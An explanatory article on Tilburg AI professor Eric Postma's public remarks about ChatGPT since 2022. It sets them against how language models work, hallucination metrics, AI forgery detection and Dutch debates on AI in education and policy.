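# Eric Postma on ChatGPT and generative AI since 2022

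## Who is Eric Postma, and what is on record of his views on ChatGPT?

Eric Postma is professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at Tilburg University, in the southern Netherlands, and at the Jheronimus Academy of Data Science (JADS) in nearby 's-Hertogenbosch. He studies pattern recognition, the task of finding regularities in data such as images or signals. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, he explained it to Dutch audiences, including members of parliament and graduates of his university. The record of what he told them consists mostly of a few short texts from the spring of 2023.

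ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next, which lets it write. According to Wiersma and Dawitz's *ChatGPT workshop voor docenten* (2023), Jelle Zuidema, a language researcher in Amsterdam, told teachers in January 2023 that it produces plausible continuations of a text. Language models are a form of generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video, while other AI only classifies or measures. Much of the debate in 2023 was about whether ChatGPT was a step towards general intelligence, the ability to handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

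### From physics to patterns

In *Postma's patterns*, a Tilburg University interview of 24 August 2020, Postma recalled studying theoretical physics in Nijmegen and reading Einstein's popular book on relativity, which left him curious about how people perceive things at everyday speeds. He switched to psychology and then to cognitive science, with a minor in computer science. Researchers in Nijmegen at the time favoured models built from IF-THEN rules, which a programmer writes to tell the machine what to do in each case. Postma wanted to work with artificial neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain that learn from examples, so he went to Leiden to write his master's thesis on them. Work with large neural networks is now called deep learning, and the language model behind ChatGPT is one such network.

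Postma took his doctorate at Maastricht in 1994. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Eric Postma*, his thesis presented a neural model of covert attention (attending to something without turning your eyes to it), and his supervisor was the computer scientist Jaap van den Herik. In 2002 Postma, Levente Kocsis and two others published a way of using a neural network to order the moves a chess program searches. Trying good moves first lets the usual search method, alpha-beta, skip more lines of play that cannot affect the program's choice. The same year he co-wrote a paper on predicting moves in the board game Go. In 2008 he followed Van den Herik to Tilburg to set up a research centre there.

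Tilburg University's page on Eric Postma lists him as a full professor in the School of Humanities and Digital Sciences. At JADS, he directs a laboratory for responsible AI and co-directs, with Uzay Kaymak, a project that uses AI to speed up the energy and water transition in the Caribbean. His JADS page describes his research as "tasks on which AI and humans compete", with examples including art attribution, exoplanets and medical diagnosis.

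Postma's work on art began with a visit to the Van Gogh Museum. He told Tilburg University that experts there kept talking about the "rhythm" of Van Gogh's brushwork but could not really put into words what it was. He wanted an algorithm that could pick out the pattern in the texture of the paint. A later project dealt with forgeries. A neural network needs many fakes to learn from, but museums and dealers know of only a limited number. *Synthetic images aid the recognition of human-made art forgeries*, published in *PLOS ONE* by Ostmeyer, Schaerf, Postma and three colleagues, reports that adding computer-generated artworks to the training set helped. Buividovich, in *(Machine) Learning to create artwork and quantum fields*, names the company Art Recognition among the partners. Postma has therefore used generative AI as a research tool as well as lecturing about it. He had also worked on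 a related subject earlier, publishing a paper with Nanne van Noord in 2018 on image inpainting, the filling in of missing parts of a picture.

NASA's Kepler and TESS satellites measured the brightness of stars over time, and the data are public. A small dip in brightness may mean that an exoplanet, a planet around a star other than the sun, is passing in front. People are good at spotting these dips by eye, and Postma and two co-workers wanted to find out whether AI could do it as well. TU Eindhoven lists a May 2025 paper, co-written by Postma, on predicting how well patients with a glioma, a kind of brain tumour, will think and remember three months after surgery. He has also worked with the aid organisation Welthungerhilfe on recognising malnutrition in children from a few photographs.

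### Why people asked him about a chatbot

JADS lists Postma's expertise as image analysis, signal analysis and deep learning, but not language, so he is not the obvious person to explain a program that writes. For its article on ChatGPT, *The impact of a new 'writing robot'*, the Tilburg university newspaper Univers consulted two of the university's language specialists, Krahmer and Van der Lee.

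Still, Postma's background suits the subject better than it first appears. ChatGPT is built on neural networks, which he has worked with since his master's thesis. He has always studied how people and machines do the same task and where they differ, a question that chatbots capable of writing passable essays now raise for everybody. His training in psychology helps him with the human side, which many engineers would have to leave alone. He is therefore well qualified to comment on how neural networks learn and how to compare them with people. On the finer points of language models, he is closer to a well-informed researcher from a neighbouring field.

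Postma gave a public lecture on AI in Maastricht on 15 April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Maastricht University's *Past events* lists the date and speaker, and the summary in the university's *Threats and Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence* describes a history of AI, an explanation of deep learning, its limits and threats, and a closing sketch of how AI might make the world better.

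Postma gave more opinions, and blunter ones, in the August 2020 interview. He said that he made a point of giving people a realistic picture of what AI could and could not do, and called predictions of robots ruling the world in thirty years "sheer nonsense". He said AI systems were very good at detecting patterns but did not understand how the world works. He was also concerned about how they were trained. Object recognition systems from companies like Google and Facebook, he said, recognised toothbrushes from rich countries expertly but failed on those from poor ones, because the companies had trained them on pictures from rich countries. He blamed the training, not the systems themselves. He wanted a national or European authority to certify AI systems, and said he had been arguing for one for quite some time. He also regretted that most politicians and policymakers had no technical background.

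### The record since ChatGPT

By January 2023 Dutch politicians had started asking. Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Meenen (2023), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, put written questions about AI to five members of the government. The two, both members of parliament for the liberal party D66, opened with press reports from two days earlier about pupils doing their homework with ChatGPT. Three months later Postma was in The Hague. His known statements and appearances on the subject are these:

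| Date | Occasion | What survives in writing |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2023 | Briefing for members of parliament, The Hague | The agenda, and a few lines by Postma afterwards |
| 31 May 2023 (date of the web page) | Online lecture for Tilburg graduates | An introduction with one sentence in his words |
| 12 June 2023 | Interview with Tilburg University | Several paragraphs of direct quotation |
| 27 November 2024 | Keynote at a public evening in Eindhoven | The organisers' announcement |
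| March 2025 (date of the slides) | Workshop by students from Eindhoven | One sentence, probably his, with no source |

The briefing is the most official item. Tweede Kamer's *Masterclass ChatGPT* (2023) is the agenda for a public hour that the committee for Digital Affairs planned on chatbots and what they would mean for education and business. The committee gave Postma the technical part, explaining how ChatGPT works and where it stands within AI. The agenda was drawn up two weeks in advance, so it doesn't show what he went on to say. Postma later confirmed giving parliament a workshop that April, almost certainly this one, and his short account of it is the only record of what he told the members.

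The written source for the lecture is *Behind the Tech of ChatGPT* (Roelofs, 2023), part of a university series that offers graduates further learning. Roelofs introduces Postma as someone who regularly gives "down-to-earth" talks on AI to organisations and industry. She quotes him directly once, on where worries about AI come from, and otherwise paraphrases what he was going to argue. Her paraphrase is probably fair, since speakers usually have a hand in such texts, but the wording is hers and should not be given too much weight.

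The interview of 12 June 2023 is by far the best source. Tilburg University's *AI is our core business; our university links people with technology* quotes Postma at some length on what ChatGPT is and how people should deal with it. It is also publicity, as the title makes clear. Much of it covers the department's more than 80 researchers, colleagues' projects on translation, robots and search engines, and partnerships with companies. The university ran it alongside its page *ChatGPT*, which presents the university as curious about the new tools and keen to use them responsibly. This doesn't make the quotations doubtful, since Postma's employer had no reason to misquote him and he had every chance to object. But nobody challenged him. A newspaper interviewer might have asked for a prediction, or for a case where he had been wrong, while a university that wants to appear comfortable with AI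 has little reason to ask for either. The interview is good evidence of what he wanted the public to hear in June 2023, but it shows little of how he would defend it.

The Eindhoven evening matters mainly because it shows that Postma was still explaining ChatGPT in 2024, two years after its release. He stepped in for another speaker, Emile Aarts, and the announcement, Studium Generale Eindhoven's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), listed a history of AI followed by generative AI, with ChatGPT at the centre. The organisers placed him between Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who expects enormous good from AI, and Yuval Harari, the Israeli historian who is much warier of it, but that range is too wide to show much about his own view. They also announced that he would apply the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking to AI, but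 what he concluded from it is not on record.

In the slides of Platforms vmbo's *Slimmer toetsen met ChatGPT* (2025), a group of students from Eindhoven University of Technology taught school staff about AI. One slide has a single quotation and a single name, Postma's. Roughly translated, the quotation is that AI is here to stay, keeps evolving and will turn education further upside down. The students were most likely quoting him, but they gave no date or occasion, so this is the weakest item on the list and shouldn't be relied on for anything important.

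### What is missing

Searches of the regional press (Brabants Dagblad, Omroep Brabant), the national papers NRC, Trouw and de Volkskrant, and Univers found no interview with him about ChatGPT. He may well have appeared on national radio or television. His colleagues at Tilburg University also discussed the subject publicly. Janneke van der Loo and Jan de Wit were the guests on *Slimmer dan ChatGPT?* (2023), the university's podcast episode about ChatGPT in education.

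Marie Postma, also known as Marie Šafář Postma, is a different person from Eric Postma, although both are professors at Tilburg, have posts at JADS and comment on AI. She was born in the former Czechoslovakia in 1974 and trained in linguistics and logic, according to Tilburg University. She has also been in the news more recently than he has. In *De wetenschapper krijgt een nieuwe rol*, Baijens (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that Marie Postma was worried about AI agents that carry out whole research projects by themselves, and about keeping such research open to checking. Eric Postma may or may not share these views.

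No statement by Eric Postma has been found on hallucination (the tendency of language models to present false statements as fact), copyright in the texts companies use for training, the European Union's AI Act, cheating in exams, the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, or AI agents that act on their own. No comment from him has been found on any particular model released after the first ChatGPT either, and his most recent dated quotation of any length is the one from June 2023.

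## Was ChatGPT new, and how far can it be trusted?

"ChatGPT is a PR stunt," Postma told Tilburg University in June 2023. He said OpenAI had released it to make this form of AI better known to the public and more widely applicable, but the underlying technology was "not all that new". Researchers at Tilburg and elsewhere had worked with language models for many years. His claim about the technology's age is much better supported than his claim about OpenAI's motive.

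### The technology before ChatGPT

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that relates each word in a text to other words around it. Van Baalen (2026) said in *Van digitaal onbehagen naar grip op AI in het hoger onderwijs*, his farewell lecture at the University of Amsterdam's business faculty, that this design made large language models possible.

OpenAI's GPT-3, a very large transformer, followed in 2020. It could continue a text but was not very good at conversation. Pascal Wiggers, who leads a research group on responsible IT at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, writes in *Prachtige onbetrouwbare technologie* (2025) that researchers and enthusiasts used GPT-3 and found that it struggled to produce more than a few coherent sentences.

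Training on human feedback made the difference. OpenAI published its version of this method early in 2022, about ten months before ChatGPT. Developers first train the model on example conversations, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers use these judgements to train a second model to score text as the human judges would, then use its scores to adjust the language model. Wiggers estimates that collecting enough judgements takes people tens of thousands of hours.

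When ChatGPT appeared, its basic design was five years old and its direct ancestor was two. Postma was right, and others made the same point. Within weeks of the release, Piek Vossen, a professor of computational lexicology in Amsterdam, said that ChatGPT was "not a revolutionary new system" (de Jong, 2022, *Professor Piek Vossen*). He said it built on previous versions and was somewhat better. Roelofs wrote that researchers in generative AI had seen such models coming for years and had wondered only when they would arrive and in what form.

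ChatGPT's form mattered a great deal, though. "Many years" is fair for language models in general, but nobody had spent many years using one that anyone could talk to. Van Baalen calls the release a crucial moment in the history of AI because it gave the general public access to advanced AI, which only scientists, experts and the big technology companies had before. ChatGPT had more than a hundred million users within two months. Specialists who had followed each step could easily underestimate how much ChatGPT would change for everybody else.

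### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI made very little effort to attract attention to ChatGPT, which would be unusual for a stunt. Van Baalen calls this a "stealth" launch. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced ChatGPT in a short message on Twitter (now X) inviting people to try talking to it. There was no campaign and hardly any explanation.

OpenAI's staff have described the launch in similar terms. Will Douglas Heaven interviewed several of them for MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (2023). Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, said they had thought of ChatGPT as a "research preview", and the scientist Liam Fedus said they had not wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance. They hoped to find flaws by collecting public feedback.

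Companies like to tell modest stories about their successes, so this one is not conclusive. But it fits both the lack of a campaign and the technology, since a model that learns from people's judgements benefits from more users. On the other hand, a free product that anyone can try is itself a form of advertising, and OpenAI must have known that.

"PR stunt" therefore describes the effect of the launch better than its purpose. Postma's explanation of the phrase was milder than the phrase, and he cited no inside knowledge of OpenAI's plans. He may have wanted a striking way to say that the public was discovering something researchers already knew about.

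### "Almost like magic"

Two months before that interview, Postma had given a workshop in The Hague for members of the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer). According to the House's agenda, he shared the hour with two other speakers, which gave him perhaps twenty minutes to explain how ChatGPT works. Arjan Goudsblom of TechLeap.nl, an organisation that supports Dutch technology companies, was to cover uses in business. José van Dijck, a professor of media and digital society in Utrecht, was to cover the consequences for education and the media.

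He later told Tilburg University that he had tried to do so "in intuitive rather than technical terms". One member said it was almost like magic. Postma said he could understand the reaction, because the technology has aspects "that we don't yet fully understand", but he was keen to get across the sober message that it was not magic.

Following one sentence through a language model shows how it can be partly a mystery and yet not magic. The explanation here is the standard one, not Postma's own. It uses a quiz question that Wiggers puts to his audiences: which word comes next in "Do you take milk or sugar in your ..."?

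The program first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Formulas called attention heads then link each token to earlier ones and add information from them. One head may link "sugar" to "milk", while another detects the "or" between them, a sign that the two nouns belong together. A transformer has many layers of these formulas, and each layer works on the results of the one below. After the last layer, the program calculates a probability for every token that could come next.

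The words before the question can change those probabilities completely. Suppose that someone has just said that a cup of tea would be nice. The numbers in this table are invented, but a real model produces a list of the same kind:

| Next word | Probability with the question alone | Probability after the request for tea |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | 62% | 4% |
| tea | 33% | 94% |
| porridge | 3% | 1% |
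| all other words together | 2% | 1% |

The program now draws a word at random, using the probabilities as weights, because always taking the most likely word tends to make dull text. Developers control the variety with a setting called the temperature. Halving it from its standard value of 1 squares each probability and then rescales them to add up to 100%. With the question alone, this would raise coffee from 62% to about 78% and lower tea from 33% to about 22%.

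If the draw produces "coffee", the program adds that word to the text and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text. A question mark is now likely, followed by an invisible stop symbol that ends the answer. The program writes a long essay in the same way, one token at a time. The first ChatGPT could process only a few thousand tokens at each step, whereas the models of 2025 could commonly handle hundreds of thousands, enough for whole documents.

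The model calculates the probabilities using its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of each link. According to Wiggers, the model behind the first ChatGPT has 175 billion of them. The parameters start out random. During training, an algorithm has the model predict the next word in an enormous number of existing texts, measures each error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Every operation is ordinary arithmetic, which is why Postma could say with confidence that it isn't magic.

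Researchers can't yet explain what the 175 billion parameters do together. They can read each one, but a single parameter means almost nothing by itself. In November 2023 the University of Amsterdam's *How do you humanise talking machines but without the bad parts* noted that many academic questions about how these systems work remained unanswered. Two years later Wiggers wrote that nobody knows exactly why generative AI gives useful answers to so many questions.

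Chess is a good example of the problem. Soon after ChatGPT's release, the newspaper columnist Ilyaz Nasrullah found that it started producing confident nonsense after the first move. That seemed natural for a program that predicts words and has no board. Then people discovered that a later version of the same model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, could play a game, while some newer models made one mistake after another unless the user phrased the request cleverly. By August 2025 the latest models were playing each other in a tournament, though still far below the level of professionals. All of these models could be described as "only predicting the next word", so that description is little help in judging what a particular model can do.

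### Why a fluent answer can be false

Nothing in the basic procedure checks a sentence against the world. The model calculates which words are likely to follow, and a false statement can be very likely. (This, too, is general knowledge and not Postma's own account.)

Wiggers found that several language models named female prime ministers of the Netherlands, although the country had never had one. One of the names was Wilhelmina Drucker, who was supposedly in office from 1948 to 1958. Drucker was a real person, a feminist and politician, but she died in 1925.

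In ordinary writing, a person's name nearly always follows the words "The first female prime minister of the Netherlands was". A model might therefore give "Wilhelmina", a common name in Dutch history, a probability of 30%, and a correction such as "nobody yet" only 2% (both figures are again invented). Once "Wilhelmina" is in the text, "Drucker" becomes a likely surname, since the two often occur together in texts about Dutch women in politics. A term of office naturally follows the full name. Each word fits the words before it, so the sentence reads smoothly even though it describes something that never happened.

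People usually hesitate or become vague when they are making things up, and listeners pick up on this. A language model's prose lacks these signs, because the model learned grammar and tone from all its training text and uses them whether or not the facts are right. Many newer chatbots can search the web before they answer, which helps, but they still write the answer in the same way and can get it wrong.

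### Can developers get rid of the errors?

Michael Biehl, professor of machine learning in Groningen, thinks new versions of generative AI will not remove its errors. Vlek (2025), in *The GenAI-bubble will burst, but don't give up on AI altogether*, quotes him as saying that false texts, implausible images and physically impossible videos are "intrinsic features of these systems, not bugs". Van Baalen agrees that the errors are inherent in how the models generate information, and Wiggers calls hallucination their standard behaviour. Wiggers finds it remarkable how often stringing words together still produces something useful.

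But a model that lacks an answer can say so instead of inventing one. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, measures how often models guess rather than say they don't know. Its factual knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, lets them decline to answer.

The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate, which is a slightly misleading name. A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers were false. The calculation leaves out every question that the model got right, and asks how often the model gave a wrong answer to the rest when it could have admitted that it didn't know:

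hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (all questions − right answers)

A model that got 90 out of 100 questions right and had a rate of 50% would give false answers to five of the other 10. A model that got only 40 right and had a rate of 10% would give false answers to six of the other 60. The model with the much worse rate would therefore make fewer mistakes. A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0% and be useless. The rate measures whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know, so anyone who wants to know how often it is wrong also needs to know how often it is right.

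Developers can partly control how often a model guesses. A model learns to guess if training rewards right answers and gives no credit for admitting ignorance, but it learns to decline more often if training penalizes wrong answers more than refusals. Biehl is right that the errors come from the way these systems work, and a new version doesn't automatically make fewer of them. But "intrinsic" is too strong if it means that developers can't reduce the errors.

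Van Baalen's main worry for chatbot users is more practical. He says that not knowing when the models produce false information is a bigger problem than the false information itself. Only an expert or someone who keeps checking can tell, he says, and the checking takes up the time the chatbot was supposed to save. He also warns of "cognitive surrender", a term from researchers at the Wharton business school for accepting a machine's output without judging it.

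He is surely right about the risk, but some output is much easier to check than other output. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, and anybody can read through a polite email before sending it. A list of court rulings or a medical dose takes more work to verify, and a mistake there does more damage. Van Baalen himself considers generative AI very valuable for summarising literature, producing ideas and writing code. A chatbot deserves most trust where a mistake would do little harm or be quick to spot. A low hallucination rate makes it suitable for more tasks, but its answers still need checking.

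### Generated images

Postma has said even less in the press about image generators than about ChatGPT. Tilburg University's *Listen to the science podcast about Deepfakes* (2022) lists him and the psychologist Yasemin Erbas as guests on an episode about realistic fake images and videos. The university published it four months before ChatGPT appeared, and its summary quotes neither guest.

The closest Postma comes to a written view is a technical paper on art forgeries that he published with Ostmeyer and four other colleagues. They wrote that people might use generative AI to make refined digital forgeries that spread across the internet and misinform, but that it could also help expose forgeries. Postma put his name to this joint statement, but he might not phrase it that way himself.

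The team had 126 authentic Van Gogh paintings but only 19 forgeries and imitations, 11 by the dealer Otto Wacker's circle and 8 by the former forger John Myatt. They added images from two kinds of generator, Stable Diffusion and StyleGAN, and labelled them all as not authentic. With a mixture of these images in the training set, the detector's accuracy on forgeries made by people approached 80%. Using invented pictures did no harm here, because the researchers knew they were all false and could measure whether adding them helped.

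Training on the added images also enabled the detector to catch AI-made forgeries, especially those from a generator similar to one that had produced its training images. Forgeries from a very different generator would presumably be more likely to go undetected.

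## Which fears did Postma think misplaced, and what did he advise?

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Postma rejected one particular fear about AI, the "doomsday prophecies" about robots ruling the world in thirty years. On the web page for his 2023 lecture, Roelofs quotes him making a broader claim: "Concerns about AI are often fueled by misconceptions about its current and future abilities." He did not say which concerns he meant. In the same period, he advised getting involved with AI early and staying critical of it.

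### Where the misconceptions come from

As Roelofs paraphrases him, Postma explained that scholars without technical training do not fully understand how AI works underneath, while technical scholars do not fully understand how complicated people and societies are. Postma had some experience of both sides. He told Tilburg University in 2020 that a first-year psychology course had taught him how subtle cultural differences in perception lead to conflicts. But he found the cognitive science programme "a bit soft" and wanted mathematics and computer science as well.

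The explanation is plausible because a forecast about AI usually requires estimating both what the technology can do and how people will respond to it, and an expert on one can be badly wrong about the other. To predict what chatbots will do to journalism, for example, you have to know what they can write, and also what editors will print and readers will pay for.

A professor in the medical faculty at Radboud University in Nijmegen made a forecast of this kind. Departing editor Mathijs Noij recalled it in *Brein uit, ChatGPT aan* (2025), a special issue on AI by Vox, the university's independent magazine. During an interview about data and AI two years earlier, the professor suddenly told Noij and a colleague that they would have no work in two years. They still had work in May 2025, and Noij was leaving by choice to teach geography. The date was clearly wrong, though one magazine is little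 evidence about journalism as a whole.

People can also expect too little. The examples in this table are not Postma's:

| | Expecting too much | Expecting too little |
|---|---|---|
| Of the machine | A student assumes that a fluent answer is correct | A critic says a program that predicts words could never play chess |
| Of its effect on people | A professor gives journalists two years | An engineer who knows the technology is old expects the public to ignore it |

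Postma offers his explanation for people who worry, but it fits people who don't worry just as well. Someone who knows little about neural networks may dismiss a chatbot as a toy, and even someone who knows a great deal about them may fail to foresee that students will use one as a friend or therapist. Siebe Bluijs, who teaches literary history in Postma's faculty at Tilburg, says in Univers' *Even my teachers in training use AI, while they disapprove of it* that students increasingly do this, and he is concerned about the emotional bond they may form with the chatbot.

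A fear based on a misconception can still turn out to be right, so anyone who wants to dismiss a particular fear still has to examine it. Postma said "often", which leaves room for well-founded concerns, and he had at least one himself. He complained that object recognition systems failed on toothbrushes from poor countries, a problem that had already occurred.

### What this implies about general intelligence

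Postma has made no known forecast of when, or whether, machines will reach general intelligence. Roelofs announced that his lecture would cover similarities and differences between artificial and human intelligence, but didn't list them. Studium Generale Eindhoven, which organised the 2024 evening, summarised the public's worries by asking whether machines would surpass human intelligence, "if they haven't already".

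His argument implies a warning against judging a machine's general ability from one impressive skill, though this usually works with people. Someone who writes a good essay on tax law can almost certainly count the chairs in a room, but a machine may have learned to write the essay without learning to count the chairs.

The Eindhoven students who taught school staff about AI gave a good example in their slides, Platforms vmbo's *Introductie tot AI & ChatGPT*. They reported that a chatbot had passed the vwo exams, the Dutch school-leaving exams for pupils heading to university, with an average of 8.87 out of 10. Later they challenged the staff to have ChatGPT make a picture of a wine glass filled to the brim. They evidently expected it to fail, because they then asked why the AI doesn't admit that it can't do it. Image generators learn from existing pictures, and people rarely photograph a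 wine glass that full.

Someone would have overrated the program after seeing only the exam marks, or underrated it after seeing only the glass. The low opinion would also have quickly become outdated, because newer generators can fill the glass.

This makes "future abilities" the difficult part of Postma's sentence. You can correct a mistake about what a chatbot does now by trying it, but you can't yet check what one will do in ten years. Anyone who calls another person's forecast a misconception is therefore making a forecast too.

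The same problem affects what he said in 2020. His thirty years run until 2050, so the prediction about robots can't be checked yet. His reason was that AI systems lacked understanding of the world, which was a fair description of the image recognition systems of 2020. But it was a weak reason even then to call a prediction for 2050 "sheer nonsense", because it assumed that the systems would stay much as they were. AI has advanced enormously since, and it is unknown whether Postma would still use the phrase.

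A machine also doesn't have to understand the planet to be dangerous. It only has to be good enough at a task that matters, or bad at one that people have trusted it with. The argument that AI lacks understanding counts against the fear that machines will grasp the world as we do and decide to take it over, but it barely addresses the harm a competent, badly directed system could do.

### Getting into the sea

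In June 2023, Postma told Tilburg University that generative AI was like a tsunami, and that people who know one is coming have an advantage. He advised individuals, companies, scientists and society at large to get into the sea and ride the swell rather than risk "standing on the beach and being engulfed by the water".

The advice has some basis in how tsunamis behave. In deep water a tsunami is low and passes under a ship almost unnoticed, rising only as it nears the coast, so skippers who are warned in time do head out to sea. But that option requires a ship. Postma described his university, which has a large AI department, as "comfortably offshore". A primary school or a small accountancy firm has no such department, and he did not say how they should follow his advice.

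Annelieke Mooij, who teaches constitutional and administrative law at Tilburg, sees this problem among students. She told Univers that some can afford paid AI that protects their privacy while others have to use free tools, and that the gap will widen if the university does nothing. She wants the university to adopt AI by developing its own tools. It already has a chatbot called Tilly, and her faculty is working on another that students can talk to when practising legal cases.

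Bluijs doesn't think universities can keep AI out completely, but he objects to the idea that AI is there and we have to do something with it, which he calls "the sales pitch from Silicon Valley". He is right about the weak point of the tsunami comparison, which is that the arrival of AI depends on human decisions. Companies decide to release chatbots, and universities decide whether to buy them and what students may do with them. Postma would probably accept some of this, since he also said that ChatGPT was not something that would just "happen to us". But he was talking about how to deal with AI once it comes, while Bluijs wants people to ask first how much of it they want.

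Postma's advice about work was very general. He did not say which jobs AI would change or replace, or what companies should do right away. His advice to "ride the wave" is compatible with almost any outcome, so he can't be credited with a prediction about employment.

### What about learning?

The one remark about education that may be Postma's is the unsourced line in the Eindhoven students' slides about AI turning education further upside down. Searches have not turned up an original source. Even if he said it, it is a prediction of upheaval, with no advice to teachers on whether to welcome it.

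Bluijs thinks something will go wrong if students leave the learning process to AI. He says he can give a student an insight at once, but the student makes it their own only by repeating it, practising it and fitting it into what they already think. He also dislikes that chatbots always answer, because a scientist should learn to ask what a question takes for granted, and a program that answers every question gives no practice in that.

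Iris van Rooij, professor of AI at Radboud, goes further. She told Vox that ChatGPT is disastrous for academic education because users switch off their own brains. Her example is summarising, which she considers an analytical skill, though many students regard it as a chore to hand over. She argues that readers get different things out of a text because each has their own point of view, whereas ChatGPT gives everybody much the same summary. She also objects to the energy each request uses, to training on copyrighted texts, and to models that outsiders can't inspect.

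Postma's account of misconceptions does not fit her very well. She is a professor of AI, so she understands the technology. She mainly objects to what students stop doing when the program works as intended, a problem that a better chatbot would make worse.

Some of the disagreement may come from what people value in their work. Serge Horbach, a sociologist of science who also works at Radboud, surveyed more than 2,500 researchers in Denmark about generative AI. The "harder" their field, the more widely they wanted to use it. Horbach suggests this is because language is central to research in the humanities, while scientists work mainly with numbers. The result could also be read as support for Postma, with people in the humanities fearing what they don't understand, but a historian may understand the machine perfectly well and still not let it write.

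Vox also surveyed 353 students and 133 academics at Radboud between February and April 2025. Of the students, 70% used AI for their studies at least once a week. Saving time was a reason for 72% of students and convenience for 67%, but only 17% wanted a higher grade. On average, students thought AI made little difference to their results. Five in six students who used ChatGPT said they regularly checked its answers, and a quarter said they always did.

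These figures are rough, because social science students made up 41% of the sample and law students only 2%, and people tend to overstate their own checking. The survey is good evidence that students had taken to AI, but it doesn't show whether they learned less. To measure that, researchers have to compare similar classes with and without a chatbot and then test everybody without one. Still, the time saved would worry Bluijs and Van Rooij, because they think students learn by spending that time on the work.

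Bluijs, who trains teachers, has noticed that some of them use AI for their own assignments while disapproving of it in their pupils. They know that they learn less this way, but they run short of time and do it anyway. This observation is more awkward for Postma, who puts a lot of faith in explaining the technology, because these teachers don't need the explanation. Bluijs suspects that universities test too much, and that the temptation to use AI will grow as long as grades matter so much.

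Van Rooij tells her students about the drawbacks of ChatGPT, and they often ask why nobody told them before. She has them sign a promise to do all assignments themselves, but she doesn't want an explicit ban on AI, because the existing fraud rules already forbid students to claim authorship of what someone else helped write. She and Postma both recommend explaining AI to people, but he wants those who understand it to make good use of it, while she hopes they will leave ChatGPT alone.

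Teachers have to choose whether to allow AI in exams. Mooij says that a teacher who allows it tests how well students can write prompts. Bluijs prefers oral exams, in which he can ask further questions. Nicolo de Groot, a physics professor at Radboud and a keen user of AI, has tried something closer to Postma's advice. In a recent exam he told students to put a question to ChatGPT and check critically whether the answer was right. This tests physics, because a student who doesn't know the subject can't spot a mistake, but it works only as long as ChatGPT makes mistakes at that level. Oral exams will stay useful for longer, because once ChatGPT gets every exam question right, a student can write "correct" each time without knowing any physics.

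### A critical attitude in politics

After his workshop in The Hague, Postma said that politicians "need to adopt a critical attitude towards these kinds of innovations", and that sharing knowledge takes away the mystique. He also recommended AI in the same interview, so "critical" need not mean hostile. He seems to have wanted members of parliament to judge AI products as they would anything else a company sells.

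He did not list the questions they should ask. His toothbrush example suggests asking whose data the company used to train the system, but a politician can't check the answer personally. Knowing how a language model picks its next word is good protection against talk of magic, but someone still has to test a particular product to find out whether it works for the people who will depend on it.

The certification authority that Postma called for in 2020 could do that. It is his most practical proposal, and it would give people with a critical attitude something to base their judgment on. He did not repeat the proposal in the 2023 interview, so it is unclear whether he wanted the same authority to test chatbots.

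### Care and the energy market

In June 2023, Postma named two opportunities: optimising the energy market and easing the burden on medical care. He gave no details. In energy, the obvious use is forecasting. Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match from moment to moment, so with better forecasts of sun, wind and consumption, less reserve power has to stand ready.

He already preferred uses of this kind in 2020, when he told Tilburg University about work on detecting deforestation and, with The Ocean Cleanup, on tracing plastic in rivers. He said such projects took priority for him over commercial AI. He also hoped that the extra money going to AI after the COVID-19 pandemic would mainly help prevent a climate catastrophe.

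Hardly any of these uses requires a chatbot. A program that finds felled trees in an image classifies or measures, as do most of the medical systems Postma has worked on. One academic in the Vox survey also distinguished such tasks from ChatGPT, calling machine learning extremely useful for heavy calculation and recognition. Someone who distrusts chatbots can therefore accept all of Postma's advice on care and energy. A hospital might also ease the burden by using a language model to draft letters and reports, but Postma did not mention that.

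The other speakers at his 2024 evening in Eindhoven worked on medical AI of this more specialised kind. According to Studium Generale Eindhoven, Nicola Pezzotti was to talk about using deep learning to improve Philips' MRI scanners. Nienke Bakx, who had just finished a doctorate on AI in breast cancer care, was to discuss AI in radiotherapy and people's reluctance to rate its output above traditional clinical knowledge.

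Another item in the Eindhoven students' slides shows why some reluctance is healthy. The students wrote, without giving a source, that AI detects Alzheimer's disease with 99% certainty. This could mean that a test catches 99% of the people who have the disease and clears 99% of those who don't. If 10,000 people took that test and 100 of them were ill (an invented figure), it would correctly flag 99 of the 100. It would also flag 1% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is another 99, so half of the people flagged would be healthy.

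In a clinic where 5,000 of the 10,000 patients are ill, the same test flags 4,950 of the ill patients and only 50 of the healthy ones, so 99% of positive results are correct. A hospital or health minister considering buying such a system should ask which patients it is for before judging it by the percentage.
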